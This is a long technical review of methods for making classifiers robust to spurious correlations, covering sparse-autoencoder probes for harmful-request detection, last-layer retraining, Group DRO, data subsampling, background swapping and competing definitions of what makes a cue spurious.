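If a sparse dictionary separates the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on a few of its features might ignore spurious cues without anyone removing them. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea by training linear classifiers, called probes, to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. To see how the probes handled a shift in the data, they used test prompts from datasets other than the training ones. These included new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous instruction into capital letters.

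A plain probe on the model's activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on shifted ones. Probes limited to one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training set. With about 20 features, they did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the plain probe on shifted ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Reconstruction error was part of the problem. When the researchers trained probes on the autoencoder's full reconstruction instead of the original activations, the AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on shifted ones. The autoencoder had lost information that mattered mainly under shift. Narayanaswamy and colleagues later used masking to improve probes on shifted data by 1.5% on Pythia and 2.4% on Gemma, but probes on the original activations still did better.

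The features did help find spurious cues in the training data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two sets, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before training the final probes, which also helped the plain probes and may have hidden an advantage of the sparse ones. However, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found that simple methods could reveal spurious correlations too, such as checking which ordinary web texts a linear probe scores highest. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that early gains from autoencoders in that work repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline. The DeepMind team gave lower priority to basic research on autoencoders but kept them as a tool for exploring data and unexplained failures.

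Marks objected that the experiment tested a different claim. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not make sparse probes generalise better, because a classifier that uses few concepts can still use the wrong ones. He thought a fairer test would have a person decide which features a classifier may use, as in SHIFT. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that he had changed his view because of several failed applications and known defects in autoencoders, as well as this experiment. He also thought such a large gap suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

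Marks thinks SHIFT's main promise is that it could remove a known cue without labelled data that isolate the cue, which linear erasure can't do. Another commenter doubted that such data would often be impossible to get in practice, since people willing to put that much effort into interpreting a model could create the data instead.

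## When does retraining only the last layer repair a classifier?

A few hundred examples in which the cue and the label disagree may be enough to repair a classifier without finding or removing any internal feature. One can use them to refit only the last linear layer, which sets how much each feature counts, and leave the network's representation unchanged. On the standard image benchmarks, this closes most of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. It works if the representation contains the core feature and a linear layer can separate that feature from the cue.

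### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 under the name Deep Feature Reweighting:

1. Train the network on the full training set in the standard way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Build a small balanced set from examples the network has not trained on. Keep every example from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
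4. Compute the representations of these examples, put all features on the same scale and fit a new last layer.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the fit minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·φ(xᵢ) + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|,

where φ(x) is the frozen representation, w and b are the new layer's weights and constant, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This kind of penalty sets the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. On Waterbirds, the balanced set has only about 500 images for 2,048 features, so a layer without the penalty can fit the labels using accidental patterns. Leaving the penalty out lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7%.

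As a small example of how the weights change, suppose the representation has two coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the two classes are equally common. The core coordinate matches the label on 90% of images, because the network sometimes encodes the bird incorrectly. The cue coordinate matches it on 95% of the training images. If the two coordinates err independently, the best weights without a penalty are the log-odds, ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for the core coordinate and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the cue. In a balanced set, the cue matches the label half the time, so its weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0.

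| Data for the last layer | Core weight | Cue weight | Accuracy where the cue matches the label | Accuracy where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 2.20 | 2.94 | 100% | 0% |
| Balanced set | 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% |

The core weight stays the same because the core coordinate is equally reliable in both sets. Average accuracy on data like the training set falls from 95% to 90%, because the cue was useful there. Real classifiers show a similar drop. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

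The repair depends on the balanced set, and building that set requires knowing the background of every image. Half of its images are disambiguating data, such as waterbirds on land labeled as waterbirds. Deep Feature Reweighting therefore does not solve the strictest form of the problem, in which all the available data are ambiguous.

### Does standard training learn the core feature?

Kirichenko and colleagues first tested whether networks had learned the core feature, the bird, by removing the spurious cue, the background. A network with standard training on Waterbirds had 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the original test images but 93.7% when the same birds appeared on a plain grey background. They also trained a network on data with no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Its accuracy was 38.4% on the original images and 94% on the grey ones, almost as high as the 95.5% of a network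 trained only on images with grey backgrounds.

They then retrained the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks originally trained on all the groups and for networks originally trained without the rare ones.

| Network | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all groups | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Same, with last layer retrained | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
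| Trained without the rare groups | 31.9% | 21.7% | 66.0% | 8.4% |
| Same, with last layer retrained | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

In the last row, only the new last layer was trained on the rare examples, so the features that made the repair possible must have come from data in which the cue was even more reliable than usual.

However, these features need not have come from the benchmark's training set, because the image networks had already been trained on ImageNet. Fitting a last layer directly to the ImageNet features, without first training the network on Waterbirds, already gave 88.7% worst-group accuracy. For a network trained only on Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy only from 6.9% to 53.9%. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, so most of the network's bird features probably come from ImageNet. CelebA better supports the claim that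 standard training learns core features. ImageNet features alone gave 73.1% there, while retraining the last layer of a network trained only on CelebA raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%.

A control experiment on two-part images gives a similar reason for caution. When a network was trained on images whose top digit always matched the label, a new last layer could still classify the clothing below. But a new last layer on a network trained only on the digits classified the clothing about as well, with 92.1% accuracy. General-purpose image features were enough for this task, so the first result did not show that the network had learned about clothing. When a harder pair of digits replaced the clothing, the difference was clearer, with 99% accuracy for the network trained on the full images and 92% for the one trained on the top digits alone.

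### Doing without group labels

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replaced the balanced set with a weighted one. They train the network on 80% of the training data and use the other 20% to retrain the last layer. Each held-out example gets a weight proportional to

β_y · e^(−γp),

where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class, β_y is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class, and γ controls how strongly mistakes count. At γ = 4.4, an image with p = 0.05 counts about 63 times as much as an image of the same class with p = 0.99. On Waterbirds, this gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight. A second penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one.

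Worst-group accuracy reached 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA. On chest X-rays from two sources, where the source was the spurious cue for pneumonia, worst-group accuracy rose from 4.4% to 56.0%, but average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 70.1%. Qiu and colleagues still used group labels to choose γ and the penalty strength, though on Waterbirds five labelled images were nearly enough.

On CelebA, inferring groups from errors wasn't enough to balance them. No value of γ worked, because the network also did poorly on a group 14 times as large as the blond men. A second network, trained to choose the weights from the first network's predictions and the class labels, couldn't balance the groups either. With weights based on the true groups, retraining gave about 86%.

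LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, choose examples by disagreement instead of error. Their method, selective last-layer finetuning, compares the trained network with a copy saved early in training and selects the held-out examples on which the two give the most different probabilities. It then adjusts the existing last layer on those examples, which are the only held-out examples that need class labels. As few as 20 labels can be enough, although the researchers also used some group labels to choose settings. The table gives their worst-group accuracies.

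| Data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining, classes balanced throughout | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Whole held-out set, unbalanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Whole held-out set, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Random selection, classes balanced | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Largest disagreements, classes balanced | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
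| Groups balanced | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

The Waterbirds results are weak evidence about how well retraining works without group labels, because the held-out images came from the standard validation set. Backgrounds in that set are balanced, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. Among the other datasets, selecting by disagreement helped most on MultiNLI. On CelebA, its advantage over random selection was smaller than the variation between random runs.

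### Why the variants work

LaBonte and colleagues also reported that holding back 5% of the training data and retraining the last layer on it, with balanced classes, improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points. This was puzzling because the cue was just as reliable in the held-out data. To explain this, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of rare to common examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the full network's training data and the last layer's, while keeping the amount of data fixed.

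Retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the data used to train the network. When the two were equally balanced, retraining brought no improvement over standard training on all the data. Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains partly to a weak baseline. Sampling the classes equally while training a whole network can lower worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments, and retraining the last layer reverses that drop. They conclude that the weighting by Qiu and colleagues works because it approximately balances the groups, and that last-layer methods without group labels probably can't outperform Deep Feature Reweighting.

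*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that involves no balancing. It transforms the representation so that its directions are uncorrelated and vary equally, then fits the last layer to the ordinary training labels. This transformation, called whitening, removes the advantage that the usual penalty on squared weights gives to features that vary a lot, which need only small weights to affect the score. Without whitening, if the background feature varies five times as much as the bird feature, getting the same effect from the bird feature incurs 25 times the penalty.

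The method raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. It assumes that the spurious cue is among the features that vary most, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that this may not be true of negation words, the cue in MultiNLI.

Their theorem also shows why whitening needs exceptions. It covers a synthetic dataset with one core feature, one cue and many noise features. In their simulation, the cue matches the label 90% of the time, and with those settings the formula gives effects on the score of 0.97 for the core feature and 0.02 for the cue. As the match approaches 100%, both effects approach 0.50. Whitening would then stop the classifier from favouring the cue because of the cue's size, but would not make it prefer the core feature.

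### Removing one component from the score

Neuhaus and colleagues offer a repair that needs no retraining and no disambiguating data. Called SpuFix, it subtracts the positive part of each of the 322 score components that people had marked as spurious, such as the bird feeder component of the hummingbird score:

new score = old score − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0),

where αₗ(x) is how far component l raises the score above its average for training images of that class. A feeder can then no longer raise the hummingbird score above that average. To apply the fix to another network, the researchers find the direction in its last-layer features that varies most closely with αₗ across the class's training images.

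They tested it on Spurious ImageNet, their set of photographs that show a cue without the matching object. The average AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763 for the network in which they had found the components, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Stronger networks gained less. ConvNeXt-L's AUC rose from 0.803 to 0.819 and VOLO-D5's from 0.882 to 0.907, with almost no change in accuracy.

The test is biased in favour of the fix because the researchers chose the photographs partly for how strongly they activated these same components. Gains on other networks were small, which suggests that much of the reliance on the cue remains, either because the matched directions are imprecise or because the cue also affects the score through components nobody marked.

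### A test on skin lesions

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested Deep Feature Reweighting on photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Coloured patches appear in 46% of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones. No real image showed a malignant lesion with a patch, so the researchers pasted patches onto 60 malignant images for retraining and 479 for testing.

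| Test group | Standard training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Retraining made the classifier better at recognising malignant lesions but worse at recognising benign ones without a patch, which became the new worst group. Le and colleagues mapped where individual units of the representation responded in each image. Some responded only to lesions, and some only to patches or other irrelevant areas. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch but switched to the patch when there was one. Retraining discarded the patch-only units but gave large weights to some of the units that switched. The researchers concluded that the classifier was still vulnerable to spurious correlations, though they warned that the maps might be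 inaccurate and that the result might not apply to other datasets.

The accuracies themselves are weak evidence that the original cue survived. Under standard training, the network was equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a pasted patch, so the pasted patches apparently didn't make it predict "benign". After retraining, it was 13 points more accurate on malignant lesions with a patch than on those without. A new cue in the balanced set may explain this, because every pasted patch was on a malignant image and the patches on benign images were real. The fall in accuracy on benign lesions may also have come from the change in class proportions. Benign images outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one in training, but the two were equally common in the retraining set, which makes a classifier more likely to predict "malignant".

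### Two conditions for repair

Le and colleagues give two possible reasons for an incomplete repair. The representation may not contain enough of the core feature, or the new layer may fail to separate that feature from the cue. A simple model makes both conditions precise. Suppose the representation is

φ(x) = c·u + s·v + noise,

where c and s are the values of the core feature and the cue, and u and v are the directions that carry them. A last layer with weights w then gives the score

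w·φ(x) = c(w·u) + s(w·v) + noise.

A repair needs weights for which w·v is zero and w·u is not. Such weights exist if the representation contains the core feature (u is not zero) and u and v do not lie along the same line. Removing the cue keeps all of the core signal when u and v are 90 degrees apart, but only 17% of it when they are 10 degrees apart, and noise can easily hide what remains.

The first condition seems to fail for the network trained on Waterbirds alone, which reached only 53.9% even with a balanced last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues found evidence for the second condition in ordinary Waterbirds networks, where the score for a complete image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This is what we would expect if the two features contributed separately.

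Reliance on texture was harder to remove. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with the original textures removed raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%. Reweighting existing features was not enough to match a network that had learned different features.

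Retraining the last layer can still repair a classifier with mixed units. If one unit carries c + s and another carries c − s, adding them gives 2c and cancels the cue s. The units that switched from lesion to patch are a more serious problem. If every lesion unit did this, the representation of an image with a patch would contain no information about the lesion, and no last layer could recover it.

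Even when both conditions hold, refitting the last layer on an ambiguous set cannot find the right weights, because c equals s in every example.

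## How does feature-level repair compare with group labels and better data?

Retraining the last layer repaired classifiers on the standard benchmarks, but someone had to record the background of every image in the balanced set. Other methods use group labels for the whole training set, edited images, a different kind of classifier, or a person's judgement about internal features. A fair comparison has to consider both the accuracy of each method and the information it uses. When the data contain a few hundred exceptions to the cue, group labels generally work better than editing features. When there are no exceptions, group labels don't help, and knowledge of the task has to come from another source.

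### Minimising the loss on the worst group

Standard training minimises the average loss, so the 56 waterbirds on land count for little among 4,795 images. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to large networks in 2019, instead minimises

max over groups g of (average loss on group g).

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. When it processes an example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by e^(η·loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the network, scaling the update by the group's weight. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 2 and 0.1. With η = 0.1, one update for each group changes the weights to about 55% and 45%. A group keeps gaining weight until the network improves on it.

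Group DRO makes little difference if the network can fit every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. On CelebA, Group DRO and standard training both had 41.1% worst-group accuracy under these conditions. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent a perfect fit, either by stopping early or by using a much stronger penalty on large weights. With the stronger penalty, Group DRO reached 86.7% and standard training 37.8%. They also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant, because accuracy drops more from training to test data in small groups. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

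### Discarding most of the data

A much simpler method does almost as well as Group DRO. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) cut every group down to the size of the smallest and then trained in the standard way. On Waterbirds, this leaves four groups of 56 images, or 224 in total, which is less than 5% of the training set. Worst-group accuracy averaged 78.8% over four benchmarks, compared with 80.5% for Group DRO, and a pass through the data took 5 minutes instead of 39.

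Giving rare groups more weight is less reliable than discarding data. In a linear problem where the classes can be separated perfectly, training for long enough leads to the same boundary whatever positive weights the examples have, but removing examples can move it. When Idrissi and colleagues restricted their comparison to weakly regularised networks, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting but only 1.5 for subsampling. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2023) shows that for linear classifiers, the effect of discarding data depends on the tails of the data distribution.

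MultiNLI was the main exception, with 68.9% for subsampling and 78.0% for Group DRO. Only about 7% of its training pairs contain one of the negation words. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that breaking such a limited correlation isn't worth losing most of the data.

### Removing sparse features from CLIP

DIAL edits features without using labels. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, designed it for networks like CLIP, which can classify a photograph by comparing its representation with those of phrases such as "a photo of a celebrity with blonde hair". The method has three steps:

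1. Take CLIP's own answers as provisional labels. Select the images that lie closer to the centre of another class, or whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different label.
2. Score each sparse autoencoder feature much as the Spurious Correlation Removal benchmark does, but without labels. CLIP's own answers determine which images show the cue, and the representation of a phrase naming the cue replaces the weights of a trained classifier.
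3. Project the directions of the highest-scoring features out of the selected images' representations, wholly or in part.

A variant called DIAL+ works without the cue's name. It finds features whose ablation changes CLIP's answer and keeps those whose ablation does so most often among the selected images.

With a large CLIP network, DIAL raised worst-group accuracy from 73.4% to 85.2% on CelebA and from 31.9% to 68.7% on Waterbirds. DIAL+ did about as well. But with a smaller CLIP network, DIAL reached only 52.8% on Waterbirds, and DIAL+ barely improved on the original 41.4%.

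The autoencoder's contribution is uncertain. Yalavarthi and colleagues also tested TIE*, an earlier method that needs some additional data but no autoencoder. It shifts image representations along directions computed from phrases about the cue. On CelebA, TIE* came within a point of DIAL on both networks. On Waterbirds, TIE* scored 7 points lower than DIAL on the large network and 8 points higher on the small one. The choice of autoencoder also matters, since two other types gave 56.0% and 41.5% on Waterbirds with the large network.

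### Classifying by modelling the whole input

A standard classifier learns the probability of a label given an input. The generative classifiers that Li and colleagues tested in 2025 learn the probability of an input given each label, then choose the label that makes the input most likely. To classify an image, they add noise to it, use a diffusion model (the kind used to generate images) to remove the noise under each possible label, and choose the label with the smallest error. A generative classifier has to model the bird as well as the background, so it can't stop learning once the background predicts the label.

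The generative classifier reached 79.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 32.2% for standard training from scratch. On CelebA, it reached 69.4%, only half a percentage point more than training with balanced classes. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but accuracy on ordinary data fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. Li and colleagues consider the computation needed to classify each input impractically high, especially with diffusion models.

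Their toy model suggests why this works and when it should stop working. The core feature equals the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with standard deviation 0.15, and the cue equals B times the label in a fraction ρ of examples and −B times the label in the rest. A simple generative classifier, linear discriminant analysis, weights each independent feature by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. With unlimited data, typical values of the two features then contribute

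core: 2/0.15² ≈ 89
cue: (2ρ − 1) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

At ρ = 0.9, the cue contributes only 4.4, however large B is. Its contribution passes 89 once ρ exceeds about 0.994, and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The preference for consistent features therefore helps when the cue has exceptions, but favours the cue when it has none.

### Making the missing examples

Researchers can generate images of waterbirds on land instead of collecting them. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) had one person mark which squares of a coarse grid contained the bird in 287 Waterbirds images, which took a little over four hours. They trained a small network on these images to find the bird in all the others, and used another network to fill in the background where each bird had been. They then pasted birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds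 and trained a classifier on the results.

The method doesn't require background labels. For each bird, it picks a class at random and pastes the bird onto a background from an image of that class. Even if every waterbird in the original data is on water, about half of the pasted waterbirds end up on land.

The filled-in backgrounds don't have to be realistic. Filling the gap with the image's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only a few points. Marking too little of the bird lowered it much more, presumably because parts of the bird stayed in the background.

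### Comparing the methods

The table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, before and after each repair. The text benchmark is MultiNLI unless marked otherwise. For DIAL, "before" means the large CLIP network without any repair. For Just Train Twice, only the final CelebA figure is available, as restated in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026).

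| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels for choosing settings | Extra data or human judgement | Waterbirds | CelebA | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (2019) | Yes | Yes | None | 63.7 → 91.4 | 47.8 → 88.9 | 66.4 → 77.7 |
| Group subsampling (2021) | Yes | Yes | None | 85.5 → 89.1 | 79.7 → 85.6 | 67.6 → 68.9 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting (2022) | Last layer only | Yes | Balanced held-out set | 74.9 → 92.9 | 46.9 → 88.3 | 65.9 → 74.7 |
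| Just Train Twice (2021) | No | Yes | None | 72.6 → 86.7 | 81.1 | – |
| Last layer retrained on disagreements (2023) | No | Yes | Held-out class labels | 81.9 → 93.0 | 67.2 → 83.9 | 69.2 → 70.7 |
| GEORGE (2020) | No | No | Outside network for CelebA | 63.3 → 76.2 | 53.7 → 87.3 | – |
| Deep Feature Reweighting with balanced classes (2023) | No | No | None | 69.1 → 89.0 | 57.6 → 73.7 | 66.4 → 63.8 |
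| *Let Samples Speak* (2025) | No | No | Validation images | 72.6 → 91.1 | 47.2 → 84.3 | – |
| Generative classifier (2025) | No | No | None | 32.2 → 79.4 | 50.5 → 69.4 | 53.3 → 61.4 (CivilComments) |
| Subtracting flagged concepts (2026) | No | No | Held-out class labels | 45.9 → 63.8 | 43.4 → 53.8 | – |
| DIAL (2026) | No | No | Name of the cue, outside autoencoder | 31.9 → 68.7 | 73.4 → 85.2 | – |
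| Automated Background Swapping (2026) | No | No | 287 marked images, knowledge that the background is the cue | 74.9 → over 92.7 | – | – |

### Why the ranking misleads

Baselines vary almost as much as the results, with standard training on Waterbirds scoring from 32.2% to 85.5%. Idrissi and colleagues got the highest figure by trying 50 combinations of settings and using group labels to choose among them. Tuned the same way, Just Train Twice scored 85.6% on Waterbirds, 0.1 points above standard training, and 4 points below standard training on CelebA. Much of its published advantage may come from a weak baseline.

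Group labels make a large difference even when they are used only to choose settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. The labels mattered more for this choice than for training. Standard training averaged 73.5% over the four benchmarks with settings chosen using group labels, while Group DRO, which uses the labels in training, averaged about 65.6% when settings were chosen without them.

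Using group labels in this way is still common. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses them to select the final model for every method it compares, including methods meant to work without group labels.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested methods without any group labels in SubpopBench, a benchmark of 20 methods and 12 datasets. Just Train Twice averaged 60.1% worst-group accuracy, about the same as the 59.9% for standard training. Deep Feature Reweighting, which here balanced classes instead of groups, did best with 66.2%. In the experiments by LaBonte and colleagues, balancing classes gave on average 94% of the worst-group accuracy of the version with group labels.

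Yang and colleagues also found that worst-class accuracy is a good substitute for group labels when deciding when to stop training. On six datasets, stopping when it peaked gave results only 1.8 points below the best possible choice on average, compared with 15 points below when using overall accuracy. This probably works because the worst group often belongs to a rare class, such as waterbirds or blond people. Worst-class accuracy would not reveal reliance on a cue that always agreed with the label. They also warn against relying on worst-group accuracy alone, since networks that scored higher on it tended to have lower precision in their worst class. In a medical classifier, that could mean more false alarms.

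These benchmarks contain exceptions to the spurious correlation even when group labels are not provided. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) describes a method that uses no group labels in training or validation and is competitive with Deep Feature Reweighting. But the method trains on half of the validation data, so it can learn from any exceptions there.

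### When some exceptions are available

There is little reason to repair a classifier by editing its features when there are enough exceptions for both training and choosing settings. On CelebA, Deep Feature Reweighting gained 41 points, while subtracting flagged concepts gained only 10. On Waterbirds, both gained about 18 points, but subtraction started from a much weaker classifier. Internal representations are more useful for finding the exceptions. *Let Samples Speak* used them this way and came close to Deep Feature Reweighting on both datasets without group labels.

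The case for explanation-based methods is stronger when exceptions to the cue are very scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared repairs on small datasets where the cue was very strong, and equally strong in the training and validation sets. Methods based on explanations of the classifier's decisions generally did better than Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting.

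The most consistent of these methods, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, works by improving the training data. It makes small changes to images that reverse the classifier's answer, then uses the altered images to remove the spurious correlation from the training set. The methods that act on a cue's direction inside the network needed group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to infer those labels by clustering explanations, but this worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. The validation sets also contained too few exceptions to the spurious correlation for choosing settings reliably.

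### When there are no exceptions

If every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, only two of the four groups exist. A classifier that uses the background alone has no errors in either group, so Group DRO has no reason to prefer one that uses the bird. Roder and Schweighofer tested this by removing the 240 exceptions from the Waterbirds training set:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy with exceptions | Without exceptions |
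|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Earlier method using exact outlines of the birds | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Automated Background Swapping | over 92.7% | 92.2% |

Both methods that rely on group labels did worse here than standard training. Kirichenko and colleagues had repaired networks trained without exceptions, but they used exceptions to retrain the last layer.

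Yang and colleagues tested datasets where the test images have properties that never occur in training. On these datasets, rebalancing the data gave no gain over standard training, whether they used it to train the representation or the last layer.

Background swapping works because a person has marked the birds, which supplies the missing information. Telling a model what to ignore can also help. When Roder and Schweighofer told Qwen3-VL, a general model that answers questions about images, to ignore the background, it reached 70.6% without any training on Waterbirds. It did much worse without that instruction.

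Background swapping does for images what deleting gendered words does for biographies. Both methods require someone to know what the cue is and separate it from the rest of the input. Separating the cue is easy when it is a lake behind a bird, but not when it is the gender of a face or the sentiment of a review.

Editing internal features could be most useful for cues like these, but the evidence is limited. SHIFT repaired a classifier whose training data contained no exceptions, but deleting words worked equally well on that task. DIAL reduced CLIP's reliance on gender in photographs of faces, where gender can't simply be cut out of the image, but CLIP was trained on a huge range of web images that probably included many blond men. Neither result shows that feature editing can remove a cue that is hard to separate from the input when the classifier's training data contain no exceptions.

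## Who decides which internal feature counts as spurious?

To remove a cue by editing features, someone must first decide which features the network shouldn't use. In SHIFT, Marks and colleagues rejected 55 of the 67 features in the circuit of a profession classifier trained on biographies. They couldn't have made that decision from the biographies or the network alone, because gender and profession always agreed in the training set. The same data could equally well train a classifier for gender, in which case profession would be the spurious cue.

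Karvonen and colleagues found that their Gemma-2-2B classifiers relied mainly on profession, so removing gender could not improve them much. They therefore treated gender as the target and removed features related to profession, using the same procedure they used elsewhere to remove gender. In the best case, accuracy on balanced data rose by 19 points to 83% for gender and fell by 21 points to 65% for profession.

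Whether a feature counts as spurious can also depend on the class, even within one network. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, describe a feature that responds to mountains. Crowdworkers judged it spurious for the classes ibex, ski and marmot but core for mountain, valley and volcano.

### Competing definitions

The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. But a spurious cue does predict the label in the training data, so the definition only helps someone who already knows which predictive attributes to disregard.

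*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examined what researchers mean by "spurious" in 287 papers. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal, but only 4% of the papers used a causal definition. The most common criterion was whether the correlation holds in new data (44%), followed by whether it is relevant to the task (36%), whether using it does harm (28%) and whether a person would use it (18%). Some papers used several criteria.

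These criteria can disagree about a patient's sex. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) examines how images from different hospitals can create a possibly spurious link between sex and predictions of melanoma, a skin cancer. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of the men's lesions in an archive are malignant and 10% of the women's, and that a certain appearance multiplies the odds of malignancy by four in both sexes. For a lesion with that appearance, a classifier that uses sex estimates

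man: odds 0.25 × 4 = 1, or 50%
woman: odds 0.11 × 4 = 0.44, or 31%.

If doctors take a biopsy whenever the estimate exceeds 40%, the man gets one and the woman doesn't.

| A cue is spurious if it is... | Is sex spurious here? |
|---|---|
| Not a cause of the label | Yes if the gap comes from how hospitals selected patients, no if it comes from biology |
| Unstable across settings | Yes if the gap disappears at other hospitals, no if it persists |
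| Irrelevant to the task | Yes if the task is to judge the lesion's appearance, no if it is to estimate the patient's risk |
| Not something a person would use | No if dermatologists take sex into account |
| Harmful or unfair to use | Depends on how one weighs missed cancers against needless biopsies, and for whom |

Ignoring sex can also produce wrong estimates. If the archive has equal numbers of lesions from men and women, a classifier that ignores sex estimates 41% for both patients. If the gap between the sexes holds everywhere, that estimate is too low for the man and too high for the woman, who now gets a biopsy. If instead the rate at a new hospital is 10% for both sexes, the right estimate is 31% for both, and using sex leads to needless biopsies for men.

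Bell and Wang point out that each criterion leaves something unspecified. Researchers rarely say in which new settings a correlation must hold, and no correlation holds in every setting. The causal criterion can reject useful predictors. For example, the brightness of the night can predict the tidal range without causing it, because both depend on the phase of the moon. Requiring a classifier to reason as people do could prevent it from outperforming them. Relying on a stable correlation can also do harm. Comments that mention some minority groups are more often abusive than other comments, but a classifier that uses this correlation will penalise innocent mentions of those groups.

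### What a causal model can settle

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned the idea that a cue shouldn't matter into a formal condition. Let Z be the cue and X(z) the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

To be invariant in the melanoma example, the classifier would have to give the same answer if the patient's sex were different and everything sex doesn't affect stayed the same. Nobody can observe both versions of a patient, so Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that an invariant classifier must meet in ordinary data, though a classifier can meet them without being invariant.

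The right condition depends on the causal relations between the input, the label and the cue. A disease causes the appearance of an image, so the scores must be independent of sex among patients with the same diagnosis. The text of a product review instead causes readers to vote it helpful, and if a shared cause links those votes to the cue, the scores must be independent of the cue across all reviews. These conditions match two standard definitions of fairness, equalised odds and demographic parity respectively, which are generally incompatible. Applying demographic parity to melanoma would mean flagging equal shares of men's and women's lesions even if men's were twice as likely to be malignant.

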